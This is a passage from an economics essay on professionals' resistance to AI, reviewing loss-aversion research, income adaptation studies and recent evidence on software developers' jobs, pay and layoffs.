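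The closest evidence on AI is Almog's companion study, but its participants risked a small bonus to protect their image, which is very different from giving up part of a salary to keep writing code. Neither Almog nor Shao and colleagues asked professionals to choose between a better-paid job supervising AI and a worse-paid one doing the work themselves. An employer could replace the invented $15,000 with a real figure by offering developers both jobs at various salaries and seeing where they switched.

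That figure would also raise the compensation a developer needs. One who loses $20,000 in pay and $15,000 worth of enjoyable work every year for 15 years would need about $363,000 today, at 5 percent interest. The lost pay alone would take about $208,000. Refusing $208,000 could therefore reflect either loss aversion or attachment to the work. To tell which, the employer could offer the $208,000 and let the developer keep writing code at the lower salary. A developer who cares about money and craft should accept, while a loss-averse one who considers the payment and the pay cut separately should still refuse.

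### What the four explanations predict

Under the fourth explanation, how long resistance lasts depends on whether workers are defending their craft, standing or control. Orchard feared that AI would end the puzzles, but found after adjusting for 18 to 24 months that they had only become more abstract. People who adapt like this should object less over time, and newcomers who never wrote code by hand may have nothing to miss. Image concerns should fade if colleagues no longer think less of people who rely on AI. Anger about control could last as long as managers make the decisions alone.

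The table shows what to expect if each explanation operates by itself. Framing means describing the same facts in a different way.

| Explanation | Framing | Compensation | Adaptation over time | Who resists most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Opposition is stronger when people see the forecast as a loss | Must exceed the lost pay if people consider the two separately | Fades once people expect the lower pay | People who recently expected to earn more than the forecast |
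| Disappointed expectations | Reminders of the career people expected increase opposition | A guarantee of present pay does little for those already below what they expected | Can last for years, until people no longer feel owed more | People furthest below the status they expected, including some at the start of their careers |
| Self-interest | No effect if people believe the same facts | Full payment ends opposition if people trust it | Lasts while there is income to protect | People with the most future pay at stake and the fewest good alternatives |
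| Craft, standing and control | Descriptions of the work and who controls it matter more than descriptions of pay | Replacing lost pay is not enough, but keeping the work or gaining a say may be | Fades if the new work is satisfying and respected, but may last where workers have no say | People who enjoy the automated tasks, lose respect for using AI or have little say over it |

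## Do income losses weigh more than equal gains, and for how long?

Only the first explanation depends on λ, a number researchers have estimated hundreds of times. Most of these estimates come from people choosing whether to take small bets, but the explanation is about salaries. Researchers also have evidence on how people feel when their income falls and how long the feeling lasts.

### Estimates of λ from bets

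Economists most often quote a loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 2.25, meaning that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as equal gains. Tversky and Kahneman obtained this figure in 1992 from 25 graduate students making hypothetical choices between lotteries. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combines 607 estimates from 150 articles reported between 1992 and 2017. Its mean λ is 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

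Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, estimated a loss aversion coefficient of only 1.31. They used 19 estimates from 17 published articles on experiments in which people could either win or lose money. They applied the same formula to the raw data from every experiment, while Brown and colleagues accepted the estimates as reported, whatever the method.

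The choice of average also matters, because a few extremely loss-averse people can raise the mean a lot. In an earlier version of their work, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) report that half of all estimates were below 1.69. Where researchers gave both the mean and the median for the same subjects, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians only 1.71. The mean can exceed 1 even when biases are equal and opposite. If one person gives losses twice the weight of gains and another gives them half the weight, their mean λ is 1.25.

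Brown and colleagues also checked whether estimates varied with the subjects, the country, the type of reward and other features of each study. Together, these features explained only 14.4 percent of the variation. Estimates from unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower than those from published ones, which may mean journals prefer larger estimates, but the difference was not statistically significant.

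The reference point is a more serious limitation for a theory of resistance. Three-quarters of the estimates measured gains and losses from zero (no win and no loss). Only 18 of 522 measured them from what people had expected, as Kőszegi and Rabin's model does.

### How a questionnaire can create loss aversion

Many of these experiments give people a list of bets with a fixed possible gain and an increasing possible loss. For example, people might say whether they would accept an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, then consider the same bet with a loss of $25, $50 and $100. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, point out that most of the losses on such a list are smaller than the gain, so someone who refuses a few bets at random looks loss-averse. They calculate that someone who answered this list entirely at random would have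 an average λ of almost 3.5.

Zeif and Yechiam were responding to *Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva and colleagues, 2020), which had used lists like this and found loss aversion even for losses of 2 to 7 euros. They first repeated the original questions and got a similar result. They then made the losses as likely to exceed the gain as to fall below it, and presented the bets in random order. About 2,000 people took part in these later experiments, roughly 400 in each.

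| Equal chance of winning or losing | Share who took the bet | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| $6, real money | 68.5% | 0.64 |
| $6, hypothetical | about 51% | about 0.9 |
| $20, hypothetical | 49.8% | about 1 |
| $40, hypothetical | 34.5% | 1.16 |
| $100, hypothetical | about 30% | 1.54 |

People showed no loss aversion up to $20, and weak loss aversion at $40. Diminishing marginal utility can't easily explain the increase in loss aversion at larger amounts. If the usefulness of income grows with its logarithm, a $100 loss weighs only 0.25 percent more than a $100 gain to someone earning $40,000 a year, rather than 54 percent more. The real-money result also has a weakness, because people were betting with $8 that the researchers had just given them.

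### Loss aversion or inertia?

People who turn down a bet avoid a possible loss, but they also leave things as they are. Gal (2006) argued in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion* that a preference for leaving things as they are could account for most of the behaviour that economists attribute to loss aversion. One example is the endowment effect, in which people ask more to sell a mug than others will pay for it. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*, Gal came to doubt the usual explanation after noticing that people in a mug experiment mostly did not care about the mugs. They may have kept them because they had no strong reason to trade.

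Gal and Rucker (2017) reviewed the wider evidence in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* and concluded that, on balance, losses have no more impact than gains. Gal adds, writing for the CFA Institute, that when people are asked how a $10 bet would affect them, they do not, on average, rate the loss as more important than the gain.

Inertia affected λ in Zeif and Yechiam's experiments, but much less than the size of the stakes did. The average λ was 1.00 when people had to accept or reject a $6 bet, and 0.84 when they had to choose between the bet and "get 0", so that neither option looked like doing nothing. These results fit Collins's (2019) conclusion in *The case against loss aversion* that loss aversion is not a general law but tends to appear when the stakes are material.

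Inertia is also a poor explanation for organised resistance. It might explain why a developer never gets round to trying a new AI tool, but not why the same developer would give up evenings to campaign against it.

### From small bets to salaries

The experiments don't justify extending the table above to assume that λ must be very large for a loss of $18,000. Someone who loses a $100 bet can soon forget it, while a developer whose salary falls has less to spend every month. People also plan around their salaries, which they rarely do with bets. The experiments do show that λ isn't a fixed trait that researchers can measure with small bets and apply to careers, so learning how a loss of income feels requires studying people whose income has fallen.

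### When household income falls

Boyce, Wood and colleagues (2013), in *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion*, used two surveys that return to the same households every year. The German one covered 28,723 people between 2001 and 2009, and the British one covered 20,570 people between 1998 and 2007. They adjusted each household's income for inflation and for the number of people living on it, and estimated this equation:

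Sₜ = β₀ + β₁Sₜ₋₁ + β₂ΔlogYₜ + β₃Lₜ + β₄(Lₜ × ΔlogYₜ) + controls

Here Sₜ is a person's well-being this year and Sₜ₋₁ is the same measure last year. ΔlogYₜ is the change in the logarithm of household income, and Lₜ is 1 if income fell and 0 otherwise. The effect of a gain depends only on β₂. A loss can also have a fixed effect, β₃, regardless of the size of the loss, and an extra effect, set by β₄, that grows with the loss. If losses and gains weighed the same, β₃ and β₄ would both be zero.

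Taking the logarithm of income adjusts for diminishing marginal utility. A fall from $180,000 to $162,000 lowers the logarithm of income by 0.105, and a rise from $162,000 back to $180,000 raises it by 0.105. If well-being followed the logarithm of income, the fall would reduce well-being by as much as the rise increased it, so any difference between the two effects must have a cause other than diminishing marginal utility.

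This holds exactly only if the logarithm is the right curve. If the value of an extra dollar instead falls with the square of income, as in the more cautious assumption used earlier, a fall from $180,000 to $162,000 would weigh about 11 percent more than a rise from $180,000 to $200,000, although the two are equal steps in logarithms. The loss would still weigh far less than twice as much as the gain.

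Well-being in the German data was life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. With controls for health, employment, marriage and other circumstances, a one-unit rise in log income was associated with a gain of 0.05 standard deviations in satisfaction, and a one-unit fall with a loss of 0.11. The loss was about twice the gain, a ratio close to the usual estimates of loss aversion from bets.

One unit is an enormous change, though. It means multiplying income by 2.72, or losing 63 percent of it. (Boyce and colleagues describe it as roughly a doubling.) For changes the size of the developer's, their coefficients imply the following, if the household lives on the one salary:

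| Change in income | Change in life satisfaction, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| From $180,000 to $162,000 | −0.04 |
| From $162,000 to $180,000 | +0.01 |

The loss now weighs about four times as much as the gain, because any loss has a fixed effect, which makes up more of the total when the loss is small. But both changes are tiny, so a person can be strongly loss-averse by this measure and still rate their life as a whole almost the same after a 10 percent pay cut.

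The British results come from a questionnaire about psychological distress, with items such as feeling unhappy or worthless. With controls, a fall of one unit in the logarithm of income went with a rise of 0.03 standard deviations in distress, while income gains went with no significant reduction in distress. Boyce and colleagues mention in a footnote that income was only weakly related to life satisfaction in Britain. They say the life satisfaction results supported their hypothesis but do not give the figures.

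Factors other than money could also explain part of the difference. Boyce and colleagues controlled for changes in health, employment and marriage, but a survey category such as "employed" covers both a promotion and a humiliating demotion. People also tend to know about a raise in advance, while a fall in income is more often a surprise. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a fully expected raise brings no sense of gain when it arrives. A surprise cut could therefore hurt more than an expected raise pleases, even if λ were 1.

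### Do people expect losses to hurt more than they do?

Several psychologists think loss aversion is mostly a mistake in predicting how losses will feel. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) gave 51 students $5 each and told them a coin flip would either win them another $5 or cost them $3. The students predicted that losing $3 would affect their mood more than winning $5. Those who won felt about as happy as they had predicted, but those who lost felt better than expected, both immediately and ten minutes later.

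The losers had not foreseen how they would console themselves. Before the flip, they mostly expected to feel disappointed, but afterwards they mostly thought about the $2 they still had. Only about a dozen losers answered these questions, so the details are uncertain. An earlier experiment with 54 people found the same pattern in a card game. People who watched a game and imagined playing it expected a $4 loss to hurt more than a $4 gain would please, but those who actually lost were about as happy as those who won.

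Kermer and colleagues acknowledge that giving participants $5 made it easy for them to find a consolation. They accept that large losses may actually hurt more than equal gains please, but think people would still overestimate the difference. A developer who has lost $18,000 a year has no such gift as consolation, though they might tell themselves that they still earn more than most people.

Merkle (2019), in *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion*, found a similar gap among people with more at stake: clients of a large British bank, studied between 2008 and 2010, when their investments often rose and fell sharply. λ was about 2.2 when clients rated the returns they expected, but about 1.2 when they rated the returns they had actually received. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018), reviewing research on emotion and loss aversion, also report that people's happiness after winning or losing is unrelated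 to how loss-averse they were when deciding.

Boyce and colleagues regard their results as evidence against this view, because the people in their surveys had already lost the income. The two are at least partly compatible, since a loss of income could hurt more than an equal gain pleases and still hurt less than people feared. People decide whether to resist AI before they know how lower pay will feel, so the λ in their predictions is the one that affects their behaviour. If that λ is too high, professionals may give up too much to prevent a pay cut. Kőszegi and Rabin also expect this of people who fail to foresee that they will adapt.

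### When a pay cut seems unfair

How a change appears on a payslip can affect whether people regard it as a loss. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) telephoned people in Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985 and asked whether various business decisions were fair. Each situation had two versions, which they gave to different people.

| Situation | Share who called it unfair |
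|---|---|
| Pay falls 7% with no inflation | 62% |
| Pay rises 5% with 12% inflation | 22% |
| A company cuts pay by 10% | 61% |
| A company ends its usual 10% bonus | 20% |
| A profitable company cuts pay by 5% | 77% |
| A company that is losing money cuts pay by 5% | 32% |
| A shop cuts an employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour | 83% |
| A shop hires a replacement at $7 instead of $9 | 27% |

In the first pair, the workers lose about the same buying power, 7 percent in one case and just over 6 percent in the other, yet nearly three times as many people objected when pay fell in dollars. A purely self-interested worker should care about what their pay can buy, so this favours loss aversion with present pay in dollars as the reference point. It also means an employer could reduce real pay with less protest by freezing pay in dollars while prices rise. After five years of 2 percent inflation,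 the developer's frozen $180,000 would buy about 9 percent less.

The last pair fits the prediction that incumbents will resist a pay cut more than newcomers.

Loss aversion can't explain the third pair, because the workers lose 5 percent either way. People seem to accept that a company may cut pay to protect itself from a loss, but not to increase its profits. A company that cuts pay because AI has made the work cheaper would usually be doing it to increase its profits, so its workers could be angry about the reason for the cut as well as its size. However, these surveys asked the public to judge imaginary employers, and did not measure how workers feel about a cut in their own pay or what they would do to stop it.

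Kahneman and colleagues also suggest that people eventually accept almost any arrangement that lasts, because they stop thinking of alternatives. Pay that seemed unfair at first can become the standard against which they judge the next change.

### Getting used to a different income

Di Tella, Haisken-DeNew and MacCulloch (2010), in *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, tested how long changes in income and job status affect happiness. They followed 7,812 people in Germany between 1984 and 2000, and related each person's life satisfaction to their income and status in the same year and in each of the four years before. They measured status with an international scale of occupational prestige. According to the 2007 version, they compared people with themselves at other times, so permanent differences in temperament could not affect the result.

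The effect of income faded and was no longer significant after the fourth year. There was no clear sign that the effect of status faded. A typical difference in status (one standard deviation) mattered about half as much as a typical difference in income in the year of the change, but nearly three times as much when averaged over five years.

This counts against the first explanation and supports the second and fourth. If professionals get used to lower pay within about four years but never get used to lower standing, lasting resistance probably has more to do with standing. But the evidence isn't that strong. Di Tella and colleagues could not rule out that people never adapt to a change in status, but they didn't show that this is true. Their estimates also combined rises and falls in income, which could hide slower adaptation to a cut than to a raise. The results also differed by politics,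 with people on the left adapting to income but not to status, and people on the right doing the reverse.

The 2007 version compares falls with rises in a separate, exploratory test. A person whose income had dropped by 2,721 Deutschmarks to 63,195 was about as happy as a person on 60,971, so the drop itself reduced happiness as much as having about 2,200 Deutschmarks less income would. The test covered only short-run changes, so it does not show how long the extra effect of a fall lasts.

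High earners may take longer to adapt. Di Tella and MacCulloch (2008), in *Happiness Adaptation to Income beyond "Basic Needs"*, found that wealthy Germans adapted to higher income, but that adaptation could take more than five years in the richer half of European countries. They studied income gains, and a developer with a large mortgage may find it harder to adapt to a loss.

### How fast the reference point moves

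Researchers can study how people adapt to losing income by observing how hard the unemployed search for work, instead of surveying their happiness. DellaVigna, Lindner and colleagues (2016), in *Reference-Dependent Job Search*, studied unemployed people in Hungary, where a 2005 reform changed the timing of unemployment benefits. In their model, people compare what they can now afford with their recent income. The newly unemployed feel a large loss and search hard for work. As they get used to a lower income, the sense of loss fades and they search less. They search harder again before a benefit cut, then ease off as they get used to the lower amount.

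This model fit job-finding rates better than most versions of the standard model, which has no reference point. According to the working-paper abstract, the estimated reference point adjusts slowly, and one rival model fits well but conflicts with other evidence.

A later survey in Germany is less decisive. In *Evidence on Job Search Models from a Survey of Unemployed Workers in Germany*, DellaVigna, Heining and colleagues (2022) asked 6,349 people on unemployment benefits, twice a week for four months, about their job search. People searched harder as their benefits were about to run out and less afterwards, as the reference-point model predicts. But a model with no reference point fits as well if it assumes that the burden of searching changes over time.

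In the Hungarian model, people can act before a loss because they foresee it, even without any news utility. But the model's reference point is recent income rather than expected income. A developer with this reference point would feel no loss until their pay fell, and would then take time to recover.

How long pay stays below the reference point depends on whether pay falls once or keeps falling. Suppose one developer's salary drops by $20,000 in the first year, while another's drops by $4,000 a year for five years. Each year, the reference point moves halfway from its old level to the previous year's pay, a speed chosen for illustration and not estimated from Hungary. The table shows how far each developer's pay is below the reference point.

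| Year | One cut of $20,000 | Five cuts of $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| 3 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| 4 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| 5 | $1,250 | $7,750 |
| 6 | $625 | $3,875 |

By year 5 both developers earn the same salary, but the first has almost recovered while the second feels worse than ever. Each developer's shortfalls add up to $40,000 over all the years. A slow decline in pay could therefore sustain resistance for as long as pay keeps falling, even among people who adapt quite quickly.

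People may also use several reference points at once, as Higgins, Kanze and colleagues suggest in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, their reply to Gal and Rucker's paper of the same main title. The developer might get used to a smaller salary and still feel a loss after learning what a colleague earns.

### What would settle the matter for high earners

None of these studies followed well-paid professionals through a lasting fall in pay. Boyce and colleagues compared each year with the one before, so they could not tell a single bad year from the start of a permanent decline. Di Tella and colleagues looked further back, but they separated falls from rises only in their test of short-run changes.

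A better study would recruit developers, lawyers and other professionals before their pay changed. Researchers would ask them what they expected to earn in each of the next ten years, and how they thought they would feel if they earned 10 percent more or less. They would then compare people whose pay unexpectedly rose with people whose pay unexpectedly fell by the same proportion, ideally because of a decision unrelated to their performance. They would also need to record whether people's tasks and standing had changed, because AI could affect both along with pay.

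Life satisfaction would not be a sensitive enough measure. In the German data, a 10 percent fall in income lowers it by about 0.024 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, a simple comparison would need about 27,000 people whose pay had fallen and as many whose pay had not. Researchers could use far fewer people if they asked about satisfaction with pay, as Card and colleagues did, and about what people were doing to oppose the technology.

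If unexpected cuts hurt no more than equal raises pleased, after allowing for diminishing marginal utility, lasting resistance in this group would need a different explanation. If people predicted a large difference but later felt a small one, loss aversion would explain why they fought the change, and Kermer and colleagues would be right that people had overestimated the difference. Asking about expected pay again each year would also show whether opposition outlasted the sense of loss.

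## Software careers: what was expected and what has happened

Software developers would suit such a study well, because AI can already do much of their work. Until someone runs it, payroll records, job advertisements and surveys show roughly who has lost what. In the United States, most established developers seem to have kept their jobs and their pay. The clearest losses are among people who trained for a first job in software and did not get one, and who therefore lost a salary they expected rather than one they had.

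### How computing came to look like a safe choice

For about 15 years, computer science was among the most popular subjects at American colleges. *Data Center Degrees Could Solve Post-Grad Woes* (Giella, 2026) reports that students heard it was one of the clearest routes to a secure and prosperous career. The number of recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering tripled in a decade, reaching about 362,000 in 2024, according to *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026). During the boom, some students got job offers without applying.

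Hiring surged during the pandemic, and postings for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022. Advertised pay across all American occupations also grew fastest around then, according to Indeed's research arm, Hiring Lab. Anyone who chose a degree or took out a mortgage then was basing their expectations on an unusually strong job market.

Suppose the developer who now earns $180,000 earned $150,000 in early 2022. Their pay has grown by about 3.9 percent a year over nearly five years. If the boom had led them to expect 8 percent a year, they would have expected to earn about $216,000 by now. Their current salary would then be a $30,000 gain over 2022, before inflation, but a $36,000 loss relative to what they expected.

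Enrolment shows that students thought computing would pay well, but not what salary they expected. The best proxy for that is probably what people a few years ahead of them were earning. The economist Richard Freeman argued in 1976 that American engineering students chose their subject largely by looking at current salaries, so high starting salaries attracted a large class, which pushed salaries down when it graduated four years later. A boom can therefore disappoint graduates even without new technology, and Hollingsworth and Forster attribute part of today's unemployment among computing graduates to the size of their classes.

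Students were also slow to react when the job market weakened. Hiring of young workers in the industries most exposed to AI fell within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Computing enrolment did not fall visibly until autumn 2025, when it dropped by 3.6 percent, and it dropped by 8.4 percent in spring 2026 (Gioino, 2026, *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up*). Most people who enrolled between 2022 and 2024 will graduate between 2026 and 2028, so more classes may reach the job market with expectations formed during the boom.

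### More developers, but fewer beginners

The total number of software developers in the United States has grown since ChatGPT appeared. It reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than in 2022, according to the Boston University report *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026).

Bessen explains this by comparing the growth of software output with the growth of output per developer. Output per developer rose by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9 percent a year between 2003 and 2022. Total output, after allowing for price changes, has grown by about 9.3 percent a year. At those rates, the number of developers has to grow by about 3 percent a year:

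1.093 ÷ 1.06 − 1 ≈ 0.03

People find new uses for software as it gets better and cheaper, so companies need more developers even though each one produces more. Bessen warns that this can end, as it did in textiles. Machines took over most of the labour of making cloth in the nineteenth century, but employment kept growing because people bought so much more cloth as it got cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had about as much cloth as they wanted, and lower prices no longer created jobs. If output per developer began to grow by 15 percent a year while total output still grew by 9.3 percent, the number of developers would fall by about 5 percent a year. But faster productivity growth would probably also lower prices and raise demand, so it is hard to say when the number of jobs would start to fall.

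The recent growth has gone to experienced developers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks employment at companies that use the payroll firm ADP. Its October 2026 update shows that since November 2022, employment has fallen substantially among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups, and grown among older developers.

Job advertisements have shifted in the same direction. In the occupations most exposed to AI, entry-level posts fell from 29 to 10 percent of advertisements between 2021 and 2026, while senior posts rose from 22 to 47 percent, according to a September 2026 Indeed Hiring Lab report described in *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* (Duprey, 2026). Even if the total number of advertisements had stayed the same, entry-level ones would have fallen by about two-thirds, and in software the total has fallen steeply since 2022. The workforce has changed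 less. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that companies adopting AI increased their senior staff by 6.7 percent over five years, while their junior staff shrank by 3 percent.

### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on young workers. The latest version uses ADP's records up to June 2026 for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of companies. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or greatly speed up. They compared how employment had changed in each group for workers of different ages. Software development is in the most exposed group.

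Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If young people's employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, it would also have grown by 10 percent. The shortfall is therefore:

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19 percent

In July 2025 the gap was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, so there is no sign of mass job losses.

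The gap arose because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Workers of all ages have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022. This helps explain how the number of developers could grow while job advertisements fell, since a company that loses few people can grow without advertising many jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people in each occupation use Anthropic's AI model Claude. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users hand whole tasks over to the model, and did not fall in the same way where users mainly work through tasks with it. One possible reason is that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice, and new graduates have had little practice.

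### Is AI the cause?

None of this proves that AI caused the shortfall, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues say. To test other explanations, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for differences between them. The table shows the gap in employment growth for people aged 22 to 25 at companies with records going back to 2018.

| What they allowed for | Gap in percentage points |
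|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three together | −8.0, not statistically significant |

Some Google economists blamed the fall in hiring on interest rates, which began rising in March 2022. Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the results here. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies.

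Iscenko and Millet (2026) object that almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, when companies had had only about six months to react to ChatGPT. The Stanford economists partly accept this. With their fullest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and on its website the Lab attributes the earlier falls mostly to other causes.

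During the pandemic boom, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It peaked around mid-2020 and had lost that gain by November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. It has since fallen by about another 17 points, to well below its level before the pandemic. The general slump in technology hiring is not enough to explain this decline, because the results barely change when computer occupations are excluded and change only slightly when technology companies are excluded.

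Remote work may also have reduced hiring, because managers find it harder to train beginners from a distance. Natalia Emanuel, an economist at the New York Fed, told CBS News that remote work explains most of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, from 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022–2025. Remote work explains only a little of the gap in the Stanford data. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* instead attributes the problem to low hiring in every industry. That could hurt all beginners, but it doesn't by itself explain why hiring fell further in exposed occupations.

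Controlling for education narrows the gap the most, by about half. This may be because graduates have had problems unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also be best at what colleges teach, in which case controlling for education hides part of AI's effect.

The payroll sample may also overstate the national gap between the most and least exposed groups. A large Census Bureau survey shows a gap of only 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP records. Other government data are closer to the Stanford result. In a Census Bureau paper that Gioino describes, early-career employment in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mainly because of lower hiring.

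AI is probably part of the reason for the fall, but its share is unknown. This uncertainty matters more if graduates oppose AI out of self-interest than if they oppose it out of disappointment. A graduate can be just as disappointed whether AI or high interest rates removed the job they trained for, but limits on AI would not bring back jobs that disappeared for other reasons.

### Pay for people who have jobs

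Companies still pay well for experience. In the Indeed report, advertised pay had risen by about 46 percent since the start of 2021 in the most exposed occupations, compared with 25 percent in the least exposed. The shift towards senior posts would raise the average even if no job paid more, but advertised pay for senior posts also rose, by 45 percent in exposed occupations and 28 percent in less exposed ones. If the figures are in current dollars, as is usual for job advertisements, inflation will account for much of the increase.

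The Stanford payroll records show only small differences in base pay after inflation. Real base pay grew more slowly in exposed occupations among people who stayed with the same employer, but slightly faster among older workers starting a new job. A senior developer may therefore do better by changing employers than by staying.

Base salary excludes bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a senior developer's income. Cuts to either would not appear in the Stanford figures.

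According to HR Dive, advertised hourly pay in software development fell in the year to early 2026, which may reflect lower demand for contractors. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that advertised annual salaries across all occupations grew 2.9 percent over the same year.

### Graduates who did not get the expected job

Unemployment in 2024 was 7 percent among recent computer science graduates, 7.8 percent among recent computer engineering graduates and 5.6 percent among all recent graduates, according to New York Fed figures that Ngo (2026) reports in *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*. Hollingsworth and Forster give a rate of about 7.1 percent for the two subjects together. Newer figures cover all subjects combined, with the New York Fed putting unemployment among recent graduates at 5.7 percent in early 2026 and Giella giving 5.2 percent in November.

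TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) describes a paper by Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu that found nothing unusual in graduate unemployment. The rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3 percent in summer 2026, compared with 6.3 percent in 2022 and 7.8 percent in 2024. This need not contradict the Stanford study, because a computing graduate who works in a restaurant is employed but isn't counted among young developers.

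In the second quarter of 2026, about 42 percent of recent graduates worked in jobs that do not usually require a degree, according to New York Fed figures that Gioino quotes. Gioino also describes a second Census Bureau paper, which followed graduates in the 10 percent of college subjects most exposed to AI. After ChatGPT's release, their chance of having a job one quarter after graduation fell by five percentage points, and their first full-quarter earnings fell by 13 percent. About half of the fall in earnings came from lower pay within the industries that hired them, and the other half from a shift into lower-paid industries such as restaurants and retail.

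These figures suggest how large a real expectation gap might be. The invented graduate in the earlier example expected $120,000 and earned $85,000, a shortfall of 29 percent. If students expected to earn what earlier classes had earned, the average shortfall would be about 13 percent, which would leave this graduate with $104,400. But few graduates would have exactly the average shortfall. One who gets a software job may earn close to what they expected, while one who works in a shop may fall short by far more than $35,000.

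The Stanford economists measured the pay of people hired into exposed occupations, while the Census Bureau followed graduates wherever they ended up. This difference may explain why the economists found no obvious link between exposure and real starting pay for young people, despite the 13 percent fall.

The gap narrows with time but remains substantial for years in the most exposed subjects. An analysis by two research institutes, Strada and Burning Glass, suggests why some graduates never catch up. It found that within a year of leaving college, 52 percent of graduates were in jobs that did not need a degree, and 45 percent were in such jobs a decade later. Those figures cover all subjects, and most of that decade came before ChatGPT, so a bad start could hold back a career even without AI.

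### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Giella cites the job site TrueUp, which counted 208,526 layoffs at technology companies in 2026 up to 19 November. It counted about 430,000 in 2023, when AI was far less capable. However, the layoff rate in the information sector doubled in a year to 2.4 percent, and Fortune (2026) reports that Indeed attributes part of this rise to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that companies often blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The payments company Block cited AI when it announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was short of money. Snap cited AI when it dismissed about 1,000 people, shortly after an activist investor had demanded lower costs. In one survey, 59 percent of American hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when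 explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point to New York, where companies announcing mass layoffs must declare whether AI played a part. By late May 2026, only one company had said that it did, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 dismissed workers, or 0.2 percent. Companies fill in the form themselves, so some may have left out AI's role, but their declarations differ sharply from their public announcements.

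Executives may also cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do soon. In another survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21 percent of executives had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2 percent had made them because of AI already in use. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories about AI. Even if they are right, an employee laid off because of a mistaken forecast loses as much pay as they would if the forecast were correct.

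Few workers report losing a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9 percent said AI had helped them get a promotion or otherwise advance. Neither figure includes people companies never hired.

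### Fear of losing a job to AI

Workers expect much worse than this. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 people in the United States in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. They asked each person to estimate their chance, from 0 to 100 percent, of losing their job to generative AI within two years.

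| Group | Average perceived chance |
|---|---|
| All workers | 20% |
| People who use AI at work | 25% |
| People who do not | 18% |
| People in more exposed occupations | 21% |
| People in less exposed occupations | 16% |

Non-users were asked this question only in March 2026, so the survey can't show how their fears have changed. Answers also vary widely around the averages. About 53 percent of non-users and 40 percent of users put their risk below 5 percent, so a more worried minority raises the mean.

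People who use AI more also worry more about their jobs. Among people in the same broad occupation and with similar backgrounds, those who used AI for ten more hours a week perceived a risk to their jobs 3.2 percentage points higher. The more worried half of users were more likely to use AI for programming, and the less worried half for writing. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who watch AI do a central part of their job learn that it could replace them. But the causation could also run the other way, with people who fear for their jobs using AI more to keep up.

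Hartley and colleagues then tested whether jobs had disappeared faster in occupations where more people were likely to use AI:

y(o,t) = α(o) + δ(t) + β × D(o) × Post(t)

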